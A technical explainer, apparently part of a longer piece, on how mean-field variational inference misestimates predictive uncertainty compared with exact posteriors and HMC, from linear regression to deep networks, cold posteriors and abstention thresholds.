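In linear regression the answer y is a weighted sum of the input's features plus noise: y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + noise. The epistemic part of the uncertainty at an input x is the variance of that sum under the posterior:

exact variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Vᵢⱼ

mean-field variance = Σᵢ xᵢ² sᵢ²

The predicted mean and the noise are the same under both posteriors, so the predictions can differ only in their variance. The mean-field formula for this variance differs from the exact one in two ways. It uses variances that are too small, which lowers the result. It also leaves out the covariance terms, and omitting them can raise or lower the result.

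In the two-weight example, an input of length 1 along (1, 1) has both features equal to 0.71. The exact variance there is ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The mean-field variance is ½(0.19 + 0.19) = 0.19, which is 1.9 times too large because mean-field inference omits the negative covariance that cancels most of the exact variance. Along (1, −1), the covariance term changes sign, so the exact variance is ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9. The mean-field variance is again 0.19, a tenth of the exact value.

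This posterior arises when all the training data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Such data constrain only the sum of the two weights, so if one weight is higher, the other must be lower. The variance across the line stays at its prior value, 1.9 here. Future inputs that resemble the training data will also lie on the line, where mean-field VI overestimates uncertainty. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar example.

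The fitted variance is 0.19 in every direction, so it can't show whether an input is familiar. If the noise has a variance of 1, the mutual information between the answer and the weights should be 0.07 bits along the data line and 0.77 bits across it. The mean-field value is 0.13 bits for both, so no refusal threshold on that score could tell the two directions apart. The fit overstates the variance only for inputs within 13 degrees of the data line. Only about a seventh of all directions fall in that range, but all of the training data does.

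Correcting the marginal variances would make the predictive variance less accurate on familiar inputs. An approximation that gave each weight its true variance of 1 would also give a predictive variance of 1 in every direction, which is ten times the exact value along the data line.

### Why the overstatement falls on the training data

Odgers and colleagues show that the example is typical of Bayesian linear regression. Their argument uses the eigenvectors of V, which are the axes of the posterior's ellipsoid in weight space. The eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. In the example, the axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.1 and 1.9.

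Their Lemma 3.2 rewrites the mean-field formula in terms of these eigenvalues. The fitted variance of a weight is a weighted harmonic mean of the eigenvalues, in which an axis counts more the more closely it aligns with that weight's direction. The true marginal variance is the arithmetic mean with the same weighting. Both axes count equally in the example, so the true variance is (0.1 + 1.9)/2 = 1 and the fitted variance is 1/(½ × 1/0.1 + ½ × 1/1.9) = 0.19. A harmonic mean of two values tends to lie close to the smaller one, and it can never exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weighting.

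The familiar claim that mean-field VI understates uncertainty is therefore correct for inputs that are equally likely to come from any direction (Lemma 3.3). For such inputs, the average predictive variance is the sum of the weights' variances, which is 2 for the exact posterior in the example and 0.38 for the mean-field fit.

Lemma 3.4 shows that the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact variance along the axis where the posterior is narrowest. The mean-field variance is a weighted mean of the eigenvalues, so it cannot be lower than the smallest eigenvalue, which is the exact variance along this axis. The two variances are equal if the axis coincides with a single weight. If the prior is spherical, meaning that the weights are independent and have the same prior variance, Theorem 3.5 identifies this axis as the first principal component of the training inputs, the direction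 in which they vary most. The posterior is narrowest there because that is where the data provide the most information.

Underestimates and overestimates also balance each other. Lemma 3.6 shows that the ratios of mean-field variance to exact variance along the posterior's principal axes always average exactly 1. In the example they are 1.9 and 0.1. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this average, but the algebra is short. Since sᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ, each product Λᵢᵢsᵢ² equals 1, so the products add up to d. This sum is the trace of the precision matrix times the fitted covariance matrix. A trace does not depend on the axes used to compute it, and along the principal axes it is the sum of the d ratios, so they average 1.

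The ratios can average 1 even when calibration is poor in some directions, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If 999 of 1,000 directions each have a ratio of 0.99, the last must have a ratio of about 11 for the average to be 1.

The main result, Theorem 3.7, is about the training inputs themselves. Bayes' rule in this model adds the information in the data to the information in the prior, so the precision matrix is a prior part plus a part proportional to the average product of pairs of input features. Solving for that average and using the trace identity once more gives a formula for how far mean-field VI overstates the variance on the training inputs:

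average excess = [noise variance / (N × prior variance)] × (total exact variance of the weights − total fitted variance)

The last bracket is the amount by which mean-field VI understates the spread of the weights, and it is never negative. The mean-field fit therefore overstates the average predictive variance on the training data in direct proportion to how much it understates the variance of the weights. Ten training inputs on the line with an average squared length of 0.95 would produce the two-weight posterior if the noise had a variance of 1. The formula gives an excess of 1.62/(10 × 1.9) = 0.085. Computing the average predictive variances directly gives 0.180 for the fit and 0.095 for the exact posterior, which is the same excess.

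The theorem is about an average, so the fit can still be too narrow at particular training inputs. The excess is negligible when the data determine every weight precisely, because both totals in the bracket are then tiny compared with the prior variance. It becomes large when the data leave much of the prior uncertainty in place, which always happens when there are many more weights than examples.

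### One line in 1,024 dimensions

Odgers and colleagues push this to an extreme by keeping the training inputs on a single line, the one where all features are equal, and increasing the number of weights. One axis of the posterior is then narrow, and all the others keep the prior variance. If the exact variances stay at 0.1 along the line and 1.9 across it, as in the two-weight example, Lemma 3.2 gives these results:

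| Number of weights | Mean-field variance | Ratio to the exact variance along the line | Ratio across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 16.1 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 0.98 |

With 1,024 weights, the fitted variance is 98 per cent of the prior variance, even though the data reduce the exact variance along the line by 95 per cent. The harmonic mean now includes 1,023 prior values and only one small one, so the fit spreads the information about a single direction thinly over all the weights. In a run with 1,024 dimensions, Odgers and colleagues also found the mean-field prediction almost indistinguishable from the prior, although the fit had been close to exact with two dimensions.

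The fit converges to the prior only if the information along the line stays fixed as the number of weights grows. If each additional feature makes the inputs longer, the information grows too, and the fitted variance levels off below the prior variance. But the exact variance along the line shrinks towards zero, so the ratio of fitted to exact variance keeps rising.

A less artificial test fitted a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, called radial basis functions, to the smooth curve sin(x)/x. This is still linear regression, with the heights of the bumps at x as the features. The bumps were wide compared with the spacing of the data, so the features overlapped heavily. The exact posterior gave nearly the same predictions with 16 bumps as with 1,024. The mean-field fit matched it well with 16, but with 1,024 its error bars were far too wide where the data lay.

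Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*. They studied an even simpler approximation than the mean-field Gaussian, in which all the weights share one variance. Minimising the reverse KL divergence sets that variance to the harmonic mean of the posterior covariance's eigenvalues, so the many directions that the data did not constrain again dominate the result. For a regression model, they prove that the fitted variance approaches the prior variance as the number of weights grows while the dataset size stays fixed.

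They saw the same drift in an image classifier with more than a million weights and 1,000 training images. During training, the KL divergence between the fit and the prior fell towards zero while the fit to the data did not visibly improve, and test accuracy was 28.6 per cent. Multiplying the likelihood term of the ELBO by the number of weights divided by the number of examples, as if the dataset were repeated that many times, led to a solution with 87.3 per cent accuracy. In linear regression with a fixed prior, mean-field predictions are at least centred correctly, but in this network the optimum of the standard ELBO gave poor predictions as well as poor uncertainty estimates.

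### Rescaling the fitted posterior

If the fitted variances are too large on familiar inputs, researchers can shrink them by raising the posterior to the power 1/T and rescaling it, where T is a temperature below 1. The result is called a "cold" posterior. For the linear model with a Gaussian prior, this multiplies every variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. Practitioners had already noticed that cold posteriors often improve the predictions of Bayesian neural networks, and had proposed several explanations, including data augmentation and badly chosen priors. Odgers and colleagues add that cooling partly corrects the error of the mean-field approximation, an explanation that applies even when the model and the prior are exactly right.

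In the two-weight example, T = 0.1/0.19 = 0.53 makes the fitted variance exact for every input on the data line. Across the line, the fitted variance was already ten times too small, and this temperature lowers it from 0.19 to 0.1, which is nineteen times too small. Correcting the variance across the line would require T = 10. A single temperature multiplies the variance for every input by the same factor, so it can't change which inputs rank as most uncertain.

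With 1,024 weights, the same arithmetic gives a best temperature of about 0.05 for inputs along the line and almost exactly 1 for inputs at right angles to it. Simulations by Odgers and colleagues, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, showed this pattern. On new inputs from the line, the best temperature was much lower with 1,024 weights than with two, and tuning it helped far more. Using the single best setting of the weights, with no epistemic uncertainty, predicted far better than the uncorrected mean-field posterior. Overcooling the posterior would therefore harm predictions on familiar inputs much less than leaving it uncorrected. On inputs at right angles to the line, the two-weight model did better with a temperature above 1.

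They then used real regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for comparing machine-learning methods. They sorted each dataset by one feature, set aside part of the range as out-of-distribution test data, and randomly divided the rest into training and in-distribution test sets. The model was a weighted sum of 500 radial basis functions, for which the exact posterior is available. Over 15 splits, they searched 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, and repeated the search with several measures of closeness.

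The best temperature was below 1 on the training and in-distribution test sets, for every dataset and every measure. The out-of-distribution sets always needed a higher temperature than the in-distribution ones, often above 1. Many studies of temperature measure only whether predictions improved, so they can't separate a poor approximation from a poor model. These experiments avoid that problem by comparing the approximation with the exact posterior.

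The repair of Harvey and colleagues has a similar side effect. They use tempering, which increases the influence of the data but not that of the prior, and also moves the fitted mean. In their regression tests, the repaired fit matched the exact mean and variance near the data better than the other approximations they compared, but its variance was too small far from the data. Both repairs make the approximation more accurate on familiar inputs but less accurate on unfamiliar ones, where an operator would most want a model to abstain.

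### Limits of the linear result

The theorems assume a linear model with Gaussian noise of known size and a prior that matches how the data arose. The harmonic-mean formula and the average ratio of 1 hold for any Gaussian posterior. Theorem 3.7 assumes a spherical prior, but the same algebra works for independent weights with different prior variances. If the prior correlates the weights, the result can fail, because a small amount of data may then fall in a direction where the prior variance is large, and mean-field VI understates the variance there.

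Language models choose among answers instead of predicting a number with Gaussian noise, so the probability of an answer is a nonlinear function of the weights. Their approximate posteriors may also be centred in the wrong place, which can't happen in the linear case. The linear theory therefore can't establish whether a language model's uncertainty scores will be too high or too low, or by how much.

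There is reason to think the mechanism partly carries over. A trained network's loss typically rises steeply in a few directions of weight space and is nearly flat in the rest, the same shape as the posterior in the 1,024-weight example. Odgers and colleagues cite earlier findings that certain wide mean-field networks revert to the prior even on familiar data, and that mean-field networks can be overconfident on some out-of-distribution inputs. Thiagarajan and colleagues' comparison of VI with HMC is consistent with both findings.

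Odgers and colleagues ran only a small test on networks. They trained two networks on one-dimensional data from a sine wave, using IVON, an optimiser that fits a mean-field posterior during ordinary deep-learning training. Both had a depth of two, with 16 units per layer in one and 512 in the other. Each network's average prediction fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider error bars over the region where the data lay, as the linear theory would predict. They call this preliminary evidence, and in their conference slides they describe the extension to deep learning as a conjecture. The experiment compares one mean-field fit with another, so it doesn't show how much of the extra width would remain under the larger network's exact posterior. Measuring that would take a long run of HMC.

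## What changes when the model is a neural network?

In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior is Gaussian, and mean-field VI finds its centre exactly. A neural network multiplies the weights of successive layers together and applies nonlinear functions in between, so its posterior has a more complicated shape. A mean-field fit can then misestimate the centre as well as the spread.

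### Many copies of one function

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's point in weight space but not its output. A layer of h units has h! orderings, so the posterior contains h! copies of the same function (about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 50 units). The usual priors treat all units alike, so the copies are equally probable.

A network with two hidden units illustrates why a fit should not cover several copies. Its output is 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(3x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 1 the output is −1, and swapping the units leaves it unchanged. Halfway between the two copies, both units have incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 0.5, and the output is +2. A Gaussian wide enough to span both copies would put much of its probability on networks like this one. The reverse KL penalises this heavily, so VI tends to fit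 only one copy.

Leaving out the other copies doesn't change the predictions, because p(y | x, w) is the same at each of them, but it does add to the KL divergence. If q matches one of K equal and well-separated copies perfectly, its divergence from the whole posterior is ln K, or 148.5 for 50 units. Choosing a different copy can't reduce this divergence, because permuting units leaves both terms of the ELBO unchanged, as *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) points out.

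Leaving out a different function does change predictions, as in the earlier example where VI covered only one of two regions that gave opposite answers. Yet it barely increases the KL divergence. If the posterior is split evenly between two functions, each with 50! copies, a fit to one copy has a divergence of 149.2, compared with 148.5 when there is only one function.

Izmailov and colleagues found signs of both kinds of spread in long HMC runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities had an R-hat below 1.1. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 98 per cent did. Some weights had a very large R-hat, so the chains occupied different parts of weight space while making nearly the same predictions. Within a single chain, though, the predictions varied a good deal. For some test images, the probability of the correct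 label moved back and forth between nearly 1 and nearly 0.

Three samples from one of these chains appeared to lie on three isolated peaks in a flat slice through the posterior. HMC is extremely unlikely to jump between truly isolated peaks, so Izmailov and colleagues concluded that high-probability regions outside the slice connect them. They expect a single Gaussian to miss much of a region with this shape.

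### Most of the probability lies far from the mean

The squared distance of a draw from the mean is the sum of the weights' squared deviations, so for N independent weights with standard deviation σ, the typical distance is σ√N. With a million weights and a standard deviation of 0.01, the distance is 10 and varies by only about 0.007 from draw to draw, so the draws form a thin shell around the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but so little volume lies near it that practically no draw lands there.

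Small errors in each weight can therefore separate two distributions completely. If VI gives every weight a standard deviation of 0.008 instead of 0.01, the two bell curves for any one weight overlap almost entirely. But draws from the VI fit lie about 8 from the mean instead of 10, so the two shells don't touch, and the KL divergence is about 43,000. Even so, if the output depends roughly linearly on the weights, its standard deviation is only 20 per cent too small, which might hardly affect abstention.

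Errors in the fitted means can do more damage. Suppose that a model has a million weights, that changing any one of them by 1 changes the log odds of an answer by 0.1, and that every fitted mean is off by 0.001, a tenth of a standard deviation. If the errors have random signs, the log odds move by about 0.1. If they all shift the log odds in the same direction, the log odds move by 100.

Independent weights can't compensate for one another's deviations as correlated ones do, so VI has to shrink the standard deviations to keep the output steady. This increases the KL penalty in the ELBO. With a standard normal prior, a weight with fitted mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the penalty. A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 0.01 adds 4.1, and a million of them add 4.1 million. By comparison, fitting 50,000 images in ten classes perfectly raises the log likelihood by at most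 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000, over uniform guessing.

So most weights must stay close to the prior at the optimum of the ELBO. One way this can happen is over-pruning, which Coker and colleagues discuss as related work. In over-pruning, the outgoing weights of many units collapse to zero, so their incoming weights can revert to the prior without worsening the fit.

### Flat directions

The output of the network y = w₁w₂x stays the same if w₁ doubles and w₂ halves. If the data follow y = x, every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. A Gaussian centred on (1, 1) can stretch along the curve's tangent but can't bend to follow the curve. Moving along that tangent from (1, 1) leads to (2, 0), where the output is zero for every input. ReLU networks have the same symmetry, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same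 number doesn't change the output.

A minimum of the loss is degenerate if the loss has no curvature in some direction there, or equivalently, if its matrix of second derivatives has a determinant of zero. The Gaussian approximation relies on curvature in every direction. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) instead describes degenerate minima by how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance ε on the loss decreases. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this volume is proportional to ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is half the number of weights at a nondegenerate minimum and smaller at a degenerate one.

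The loss (w₁w₂)², which arises if the data are best fit by y = 0, has a degenerate minimum, unlike the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂². On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the bowl-shaped loss is below 10⁻⁴ on 0.008 per cent of the area, and the degenerate loss on 5.6 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁶ removes 99 per cent of the first region but only 86 per cent of the second. More data has the same effect as a lower threshold, so among equally good minima the posterior increasingly favours the degenerate ones, where a Gaussian fits worst. Han and Yang's theorem about mean-field fits on large datasets doesn't cover this case because it assumes regular models.

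Some flat directions, such as rescaling a ReLU unit, don't matter for abstention because moving along them changes no prediction on any input. Other directions are flat only on the training data, such as the one for a weight that responds to a word absent from the training set. An approximation that gets that weight's spread wrong will misjudge the uncertainty on questions containing the word.

Degenerate minima also cause trouble for stochastic-gradient samplers. Hitchcock and Hoogland observe that the usual convergence guarantees assume a limit on how fast the slope of the log posterior can grow, and that networks of stacked linear layers exceed it. Along the line w₁ = w₂ = w, the loss (w₁w₂)² is w⁴, with slope 4w³. A Langevin step with ε = 0.01, ignoring the added noise, goes from w = 20 to −140 and then to about 54,700. HMC would reject such a jump, but SGLD has no rejection step. In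 practice the samplers do better than the theory guarantees. On stacked linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where λ is known, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that several samplers recovered useful information about the region around a minimum. The best was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight.

### What a shallow network can't express

A mean-field fit to a network with one hidden layer can lack the uncertainty one would expect between two groups of training examples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove this for fully connected ReLU networks whose weights have independent Gaussian distributions. Let p and q be two inputs, and let r lie on the segment between them. The theorem covers two cases:

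- the line through p and q passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than either;
- the line crosses the plane where one input feature is zero, at right angles, and r is closer to that plane than either.

In both cases, the variance of the output at r is at most the sum of its variances at p and q. If p and q lie in two clusters where the variance is 0.01, the variance at r can't exceed 0.02, however far apart the clusters are. The standard deviation at r is then at most 1.41 times as large as at the clusters.

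Much of the proof follows from the independence of the output weights. With the first-layer weights held fixed, the output variance is Σ Var(wᵢ)aᵢ² plus a constant, where aᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i. Along a line through input space, each aᵢ² is zero on one side of some point and a rising parabola on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, so the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, and these could make the variance higher in between. Foong and colleagues then bound the variance that the first-layer weights contribute.

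The theorem is about the family of distributions, so a better optimiser or a different prior wouldn't help. Exact inference doesn't have this limitation. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of training inputs, Foong and colleagues ran HMC on a network with 50 hidden units and compared it with the network's infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process whose posterior has a closed formula. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed closely. Both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them, whereas VI was equally confident in both places.

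### What a deeper network can express

The restriction disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with two hidden layers and a mean-field distribution can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region. The construction needs only two units in the second layer. The first produces the desired mean, and the second produces the square root of the desired variance. The second unit's outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds the desired variance without changing the mean.

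*Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about deep networks. It starts with linear layers, which multiply together into a single matrix. Suppose two entries of that matrix are ab and ac, where a, b and c are independent weights. Because both entries contain a, their covariance is Var(a) times the means of b and c. Three layers are enough for every pair of entries to have a non-zero covariance, so a deep mean-field network can imitate some of the correlations that a shallow one lacks. The paper extends part of this result to piecewise-linear networks. It also proves that, under mild smoothness conditions, two hidden layers of unlimited width can match the whole predictive distribution, not just its mean and variance.

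They also tested whether real posteriors become easier to approximate as networks get deeper. They ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights, kept the samples from a single peak, and fitted one Gaussian with correlations between weights and one without. The correlations mattered a lot in shallow networks and hardly at all in deep ones. The test measures how much accuracy the independence assumption loses within one peak, but not how much a Gaussian loses by leaving out the rest of the posterior.

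Farquhar and colleagues compare published results for large networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and find that methods with and without correlations had similar accuracy. They read this as evidence that correlations matter little at that scale, but the calibration figures are less clear. For SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weight settings visited late in training, leaving out correlations raised the ECE from 0.020 to 0.046 in one network and from 0.028 to 0.057 in another. Of two other methods compared, the one without correlations had the lower ECE, 0.029 against 0.080. An operator who sets a threshold by Chow's rule would notice differences of this size even if the accuracy were identical.

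### What the optimiser selects

VI may not find a good mean-field distribution even when one exists. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their construction may need extremely wide layers and very small weight variances, both of which can lower the ELBO.

Foong and colleagues compared the standard deviations from VI with those of the infinite-width posterior at 300 points on a line through the two clusters. VI's were often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers didn't help. When they started VI from a mean-field distribution that already had the extra uncertainty in the gap, optimising the ELBO removed it, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

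An active learning experiment shows how this can affect decisions. At each step, it labelled the example with the highest predicted variance in a dataset on naval engines. After 50 choices, the error with the infinite-width posterior was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. With VI and one hidden layer, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices. VI never picked examples from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie in a sense between the others. With four hidden layers, its choices were about as good as random ones (0.31 against 0.32). An abstention rule that ranked questions by VI's predicted variance could fail in the same way, refusing familiar questions and answering those that fall in a gap between them.

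Coker and colleagues prove that mean-field variational inference fails more severely in very wide networks. For any fixed dataset and any depth, the predictions of the best mean-field fit converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The exact posterior still reflects the data in this limit. The proof assumes a Gaussian likelihood with constant noise, a standard normal prior on every weight, output scaled down by the square root of the width, and an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a)) with bounded slope, such as tanh.

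The argument is easiest with one hidden layer of M units. If a unit's incoming weights are centred on zero, an odd activation function makes its average output zero. Moving the average prediction therefore requires shifting the means of both incoming and outgoing weights, which adds half of each squared shift to the KL divergence. Coker and colleagues find that the average prediction is at most a constant times KL/√M. The KL divergence can't keep growing with M, because at the optimum it is no larger than the gain in fit to the data. With a divergence of 100 and an input whose features have an average square of 1, their bound is 0.94 at a width of 10,000 and 0.094 at a width of a million.

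These bounds are too loose to cover networks of ordinary width, but Coker and colleagues saw the effect in experiments at much smaller widths than the bounds require. With two training points whose targets were −1 and 1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000. The ReLU and the smooth activation functions common in language models are not odd, and for such functions Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which the fit does not revert to the prior. Still, wider ReLU networks fitted the data worse on every dataset they tried.

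The three sets of results are consistent. A shallow mean-field network can't represent the extra uncertainty between clusters of data. A deep one can, but maximizing the ELBO may not produce that solution, because the ELBO also penalizes each weight's departure from the prior. The same fit can have too little uncertainty in a gap and too much at the data, as happens in linear regression. None of the theorems determines how serious the problem is in a trained network of moderate width.

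### Is the exact posterior the right target?

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, challenged the usual assumption in comparisons of VI with HMC that success means closeness to the exact posterior. They used a stochastic-gradient sampler to draw from the posterior at a range of temperatures T, where T = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged. An image classifier on CIFAR-10 predicted much better, and was better calibrated, at temperatures below 0.1 than at T = 1. A classifier of IMDB reviews did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, both did worse than with ordinary training.

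In the cold posterior effect, a Bayesian neural network can predict better when its posterior is sharpened by setting the temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match, which Bayes' rule does not justify. Wenzel and colleagues questioned the value of approximating the exact posterior more accurately if it predicts poorly.

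They first checked whether the sampler caused the effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, the sampler agreed closely with HMC and neither showed the effect. Varying the minibatch size didn't remove the effect on the real datasets either. They also suspected the prior, which gave every weight a variance of 1. Networks drawn from it tended to assign almost all images to the same few classes. Foong and colleagues report that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, such a prior gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. But changing the prior variance in the image classifier didn't remove the effect.

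Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The altered copies carry some extra information, but the likelihood counts each image only once, so a lower temperature may partly correct the count. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared. With HMC on IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log likelihood of the temperatures they tried, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. Lower temperatures also made predictions on noisy images more robust.

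Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the IMDB classifier of Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it. Izmailov and colleagues gave that network a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so the two groups sampled different posteriors, which may explain part of their disagreement. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, a poor prior alone and artificial data curation alone. They tested the prior by training on random subsets of different sizes, since a prior has more influence when there are fewer examples. The results strongly linked the effect to the prior.

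If a dataset includes only examples on which several people agreed, its labels are less noisy than one person's would be. Suppose a person would label a certain image "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" otherwise. If three people label it independently and agree, the label is "cat" with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 93 per cent. A likelihood that ignores this selection overstates the label noise, and cooling the posterior compensates. Noci and colleagues produced a benefit from cooling by simulating such selection, but found none on a real curated dataset.

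Later work has not settled on one explanation for the cold posterior effect. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) shows that cooling only the likelihood can account for the error that augmentation introduces. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) aims to explain the effect and offers a new way to learn cold posteriors with tight generalisation guarantees. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in networks that learn to play simple video games, where scores were clearly higher at lower temperatures.

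A further cause applies to mean-field VI, where cooling also corrects some of the excess variance on familiar inputs, as Odgers and colleagues showed in linear regression. Many practitioners already cool their fits by multiplying the KL term of the ELBO by a factor below 1. Wenzel and colleagues list published values from 1/2 down to 0.00001. A VI fit with a factor of 0.1 and HMC samples at T = 1 approximate different distributions. If the VI fit answers more questions, the difference may come entirely from the temperature rather than the mean-field assumption.

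## What happened when Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was run on real networks?

Izmailov and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like comparison of VI with HMC on modern networks. They measured how far the predictions of VI and several other methods that need less compute were from HMC's.

### Sixty million passes over the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov et al. (2021) used HMC to sample the weights of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also sampled the weights of a CNN-LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews. ResNet-20 normally uses batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so they replaced it with a method that treats each image separately. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which led HMC to accept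 more proposals.

The prior's standard deviation, α, set the length of each simulated trajectory at πα/2, because a trajectory that long on a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation α ends at a point independent of its start. The prior variance for ResNet-20 was 1/5, so α was 0.447 and the length was 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001, each trajectory took 70,248 leapfrog steps. A step size five times larger would have needed a fifth as many steps, but in a test it lowered the average acceptance probability from 72 to 46 per cent.

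Each leapfrog step takes one pass over the 40,960 training images. On CIFAR-10 they ran three chains of 290 iterations:

3 × 290 × 70,248 = 61,115,760 passes

The first 50 iterations of each chain served as burn-in, leaving 720 samples in total, or about 85,000 passes per sample. Each iteration took roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, so a chain took about twelve days. VI needed 800 passes, including 500 to train the ordinary network it started from, so HMC used about 76,000 times as many on CIFAR-10. The IMDB run had shorter trajectories and took 33.5 million passes.

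On all three classification datasets, HMC had the highest accuracy and log likelihood of the methods compared. On five small regression problems, it generally matched or beat the alternatives, which included a form of VI.

### How far were VI's predictions from HMC's?

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with HMC's using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and HMC pick the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test images. If HMC gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 and the other method gives 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation for that image is 0.2. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

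| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain, compared with the other two | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field VI | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 91.98% | 0.109 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |
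| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.46% | 90.96% | 0.111 |

VI picked a different class from HMC for 11.25 per cent of the images. An HMC chain picked a different class from the other two chains for 5.99 per cent of them, so even a very good approximation could hardly agree with HMC on much more than 94 per cent.

VI was further from HMC than every other method except a single ordinary network. The deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of 50 ordinary networks trained from different random starting points, was closer than VI on both measures, even though it isn't trained to approximate a posterior. In the paper's text, the ensemble is closer to HMC than SGLD and plain SGHMC are on total variation, but in its table the ensemble is slightly further away than both. The closest method was a version of SGHMC whose step size repeatedly rises and falls, so the chain alternates between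 moving to new regions and sampling.

Total variation also limits how much an abstention score can differ, because the probability of the most likely class can't differ between two methods by more than the total variation for that image. VI's confidence therefore differed from HMC's by at most 0.136 on average. A difference that large would be enough to move many images across an abstention threshold, but whether VI was more or less confident than HMC can't be determined from this figure.

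### More confident, and better calibrated

VI's predictions had lower entropy than HMC's, so VI was more confident, as the usual account of mean-field inference would suggest. But VI and the deep ensemble were the best calibrated of the methods plotted. HMC's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy, and the single ordinary network was badly overconfident.

Suppose HMC is 75 per cent confident about a group of images, VI is 83 per cent confident, and both are right about 85 per cent of them. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, an HMC-based system would abstain on the whole group and a VI-based system would answer it. Answering would be the better decision, because the 15 per cent error rate is below the 20 per cent at which abstaining becomes worthwhile. An approximation that understates the exact posterior's uncertainty can therefore improve decisions if the exact posterior is too uncertain.

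VI's extra confidence conflicts with the linear theory, which predicts that mean-field VI has too much variance on familiar inputs. CIFAR-10 test images are familiar inputs by any standard. Cooling can't explain the conflict, because Izmailov and colleagues ran every method at T = 1. Nor can the prior, because on CIFAR-10 both methods used a variance of 1/5. (On IMDB, HMC's prior variance was 1/40 and VI's was 1/5, so there the two approximated different posteriors.)

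VI's initialization is a more likely cause. Its means began at the weights of a trained network, and each weight's initial variance was 0.01, a twentieth of the prior's. In the HMC samples, most weights had nearly the same spread as under the prior. Izmailov and colleagues also considered initial variances of 0.1 and 1, and chose their settings for accuracy on held-out images. The initial variance would not affect the result if VI always reached the best mean-field fit. Tuning it for accuracy may have favoured a fit that stayed narrow and close to the trained network.

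The shape of the posterior probably matters too. On some images, much of HMC's uncertainty comes from samples that confidently contradict one another, and samples from a Gaussian around one trained network will do this less often. VI could have too much variance around the function it covers and still be more confident than HMC, because it leaves out other functions that disagree with that one. One VI fit per dataset is not enough to separate this effect from that of the starting point.

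### Small networks, where HMC is affordable

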